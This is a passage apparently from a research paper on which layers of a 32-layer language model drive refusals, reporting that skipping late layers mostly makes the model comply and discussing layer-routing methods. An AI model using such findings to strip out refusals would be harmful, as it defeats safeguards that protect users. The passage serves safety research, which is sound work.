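Layers 18 and 20 of 32 helped the model refuse, and removing late computation mostly made it comply. These results fit Weng and colleagues' results for late MLP blocks and are hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers are simply harmful. They also suggest that defences that suppress late layers wholesale may remove refusals along with whatever harmful effect those layers have.

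Late layers are not simply protective either. SafeDepth's training keeps changes in both directions, and in its final routes the model sometimes refuses while skipping late layers that FlexiDepth ran. A layer's effect also depends on which other layers are running. Li and Harris restored single layers in a model that was missing others, so layer 20 may matter less in the complete network, where neighbouring layers can do some of the same work.
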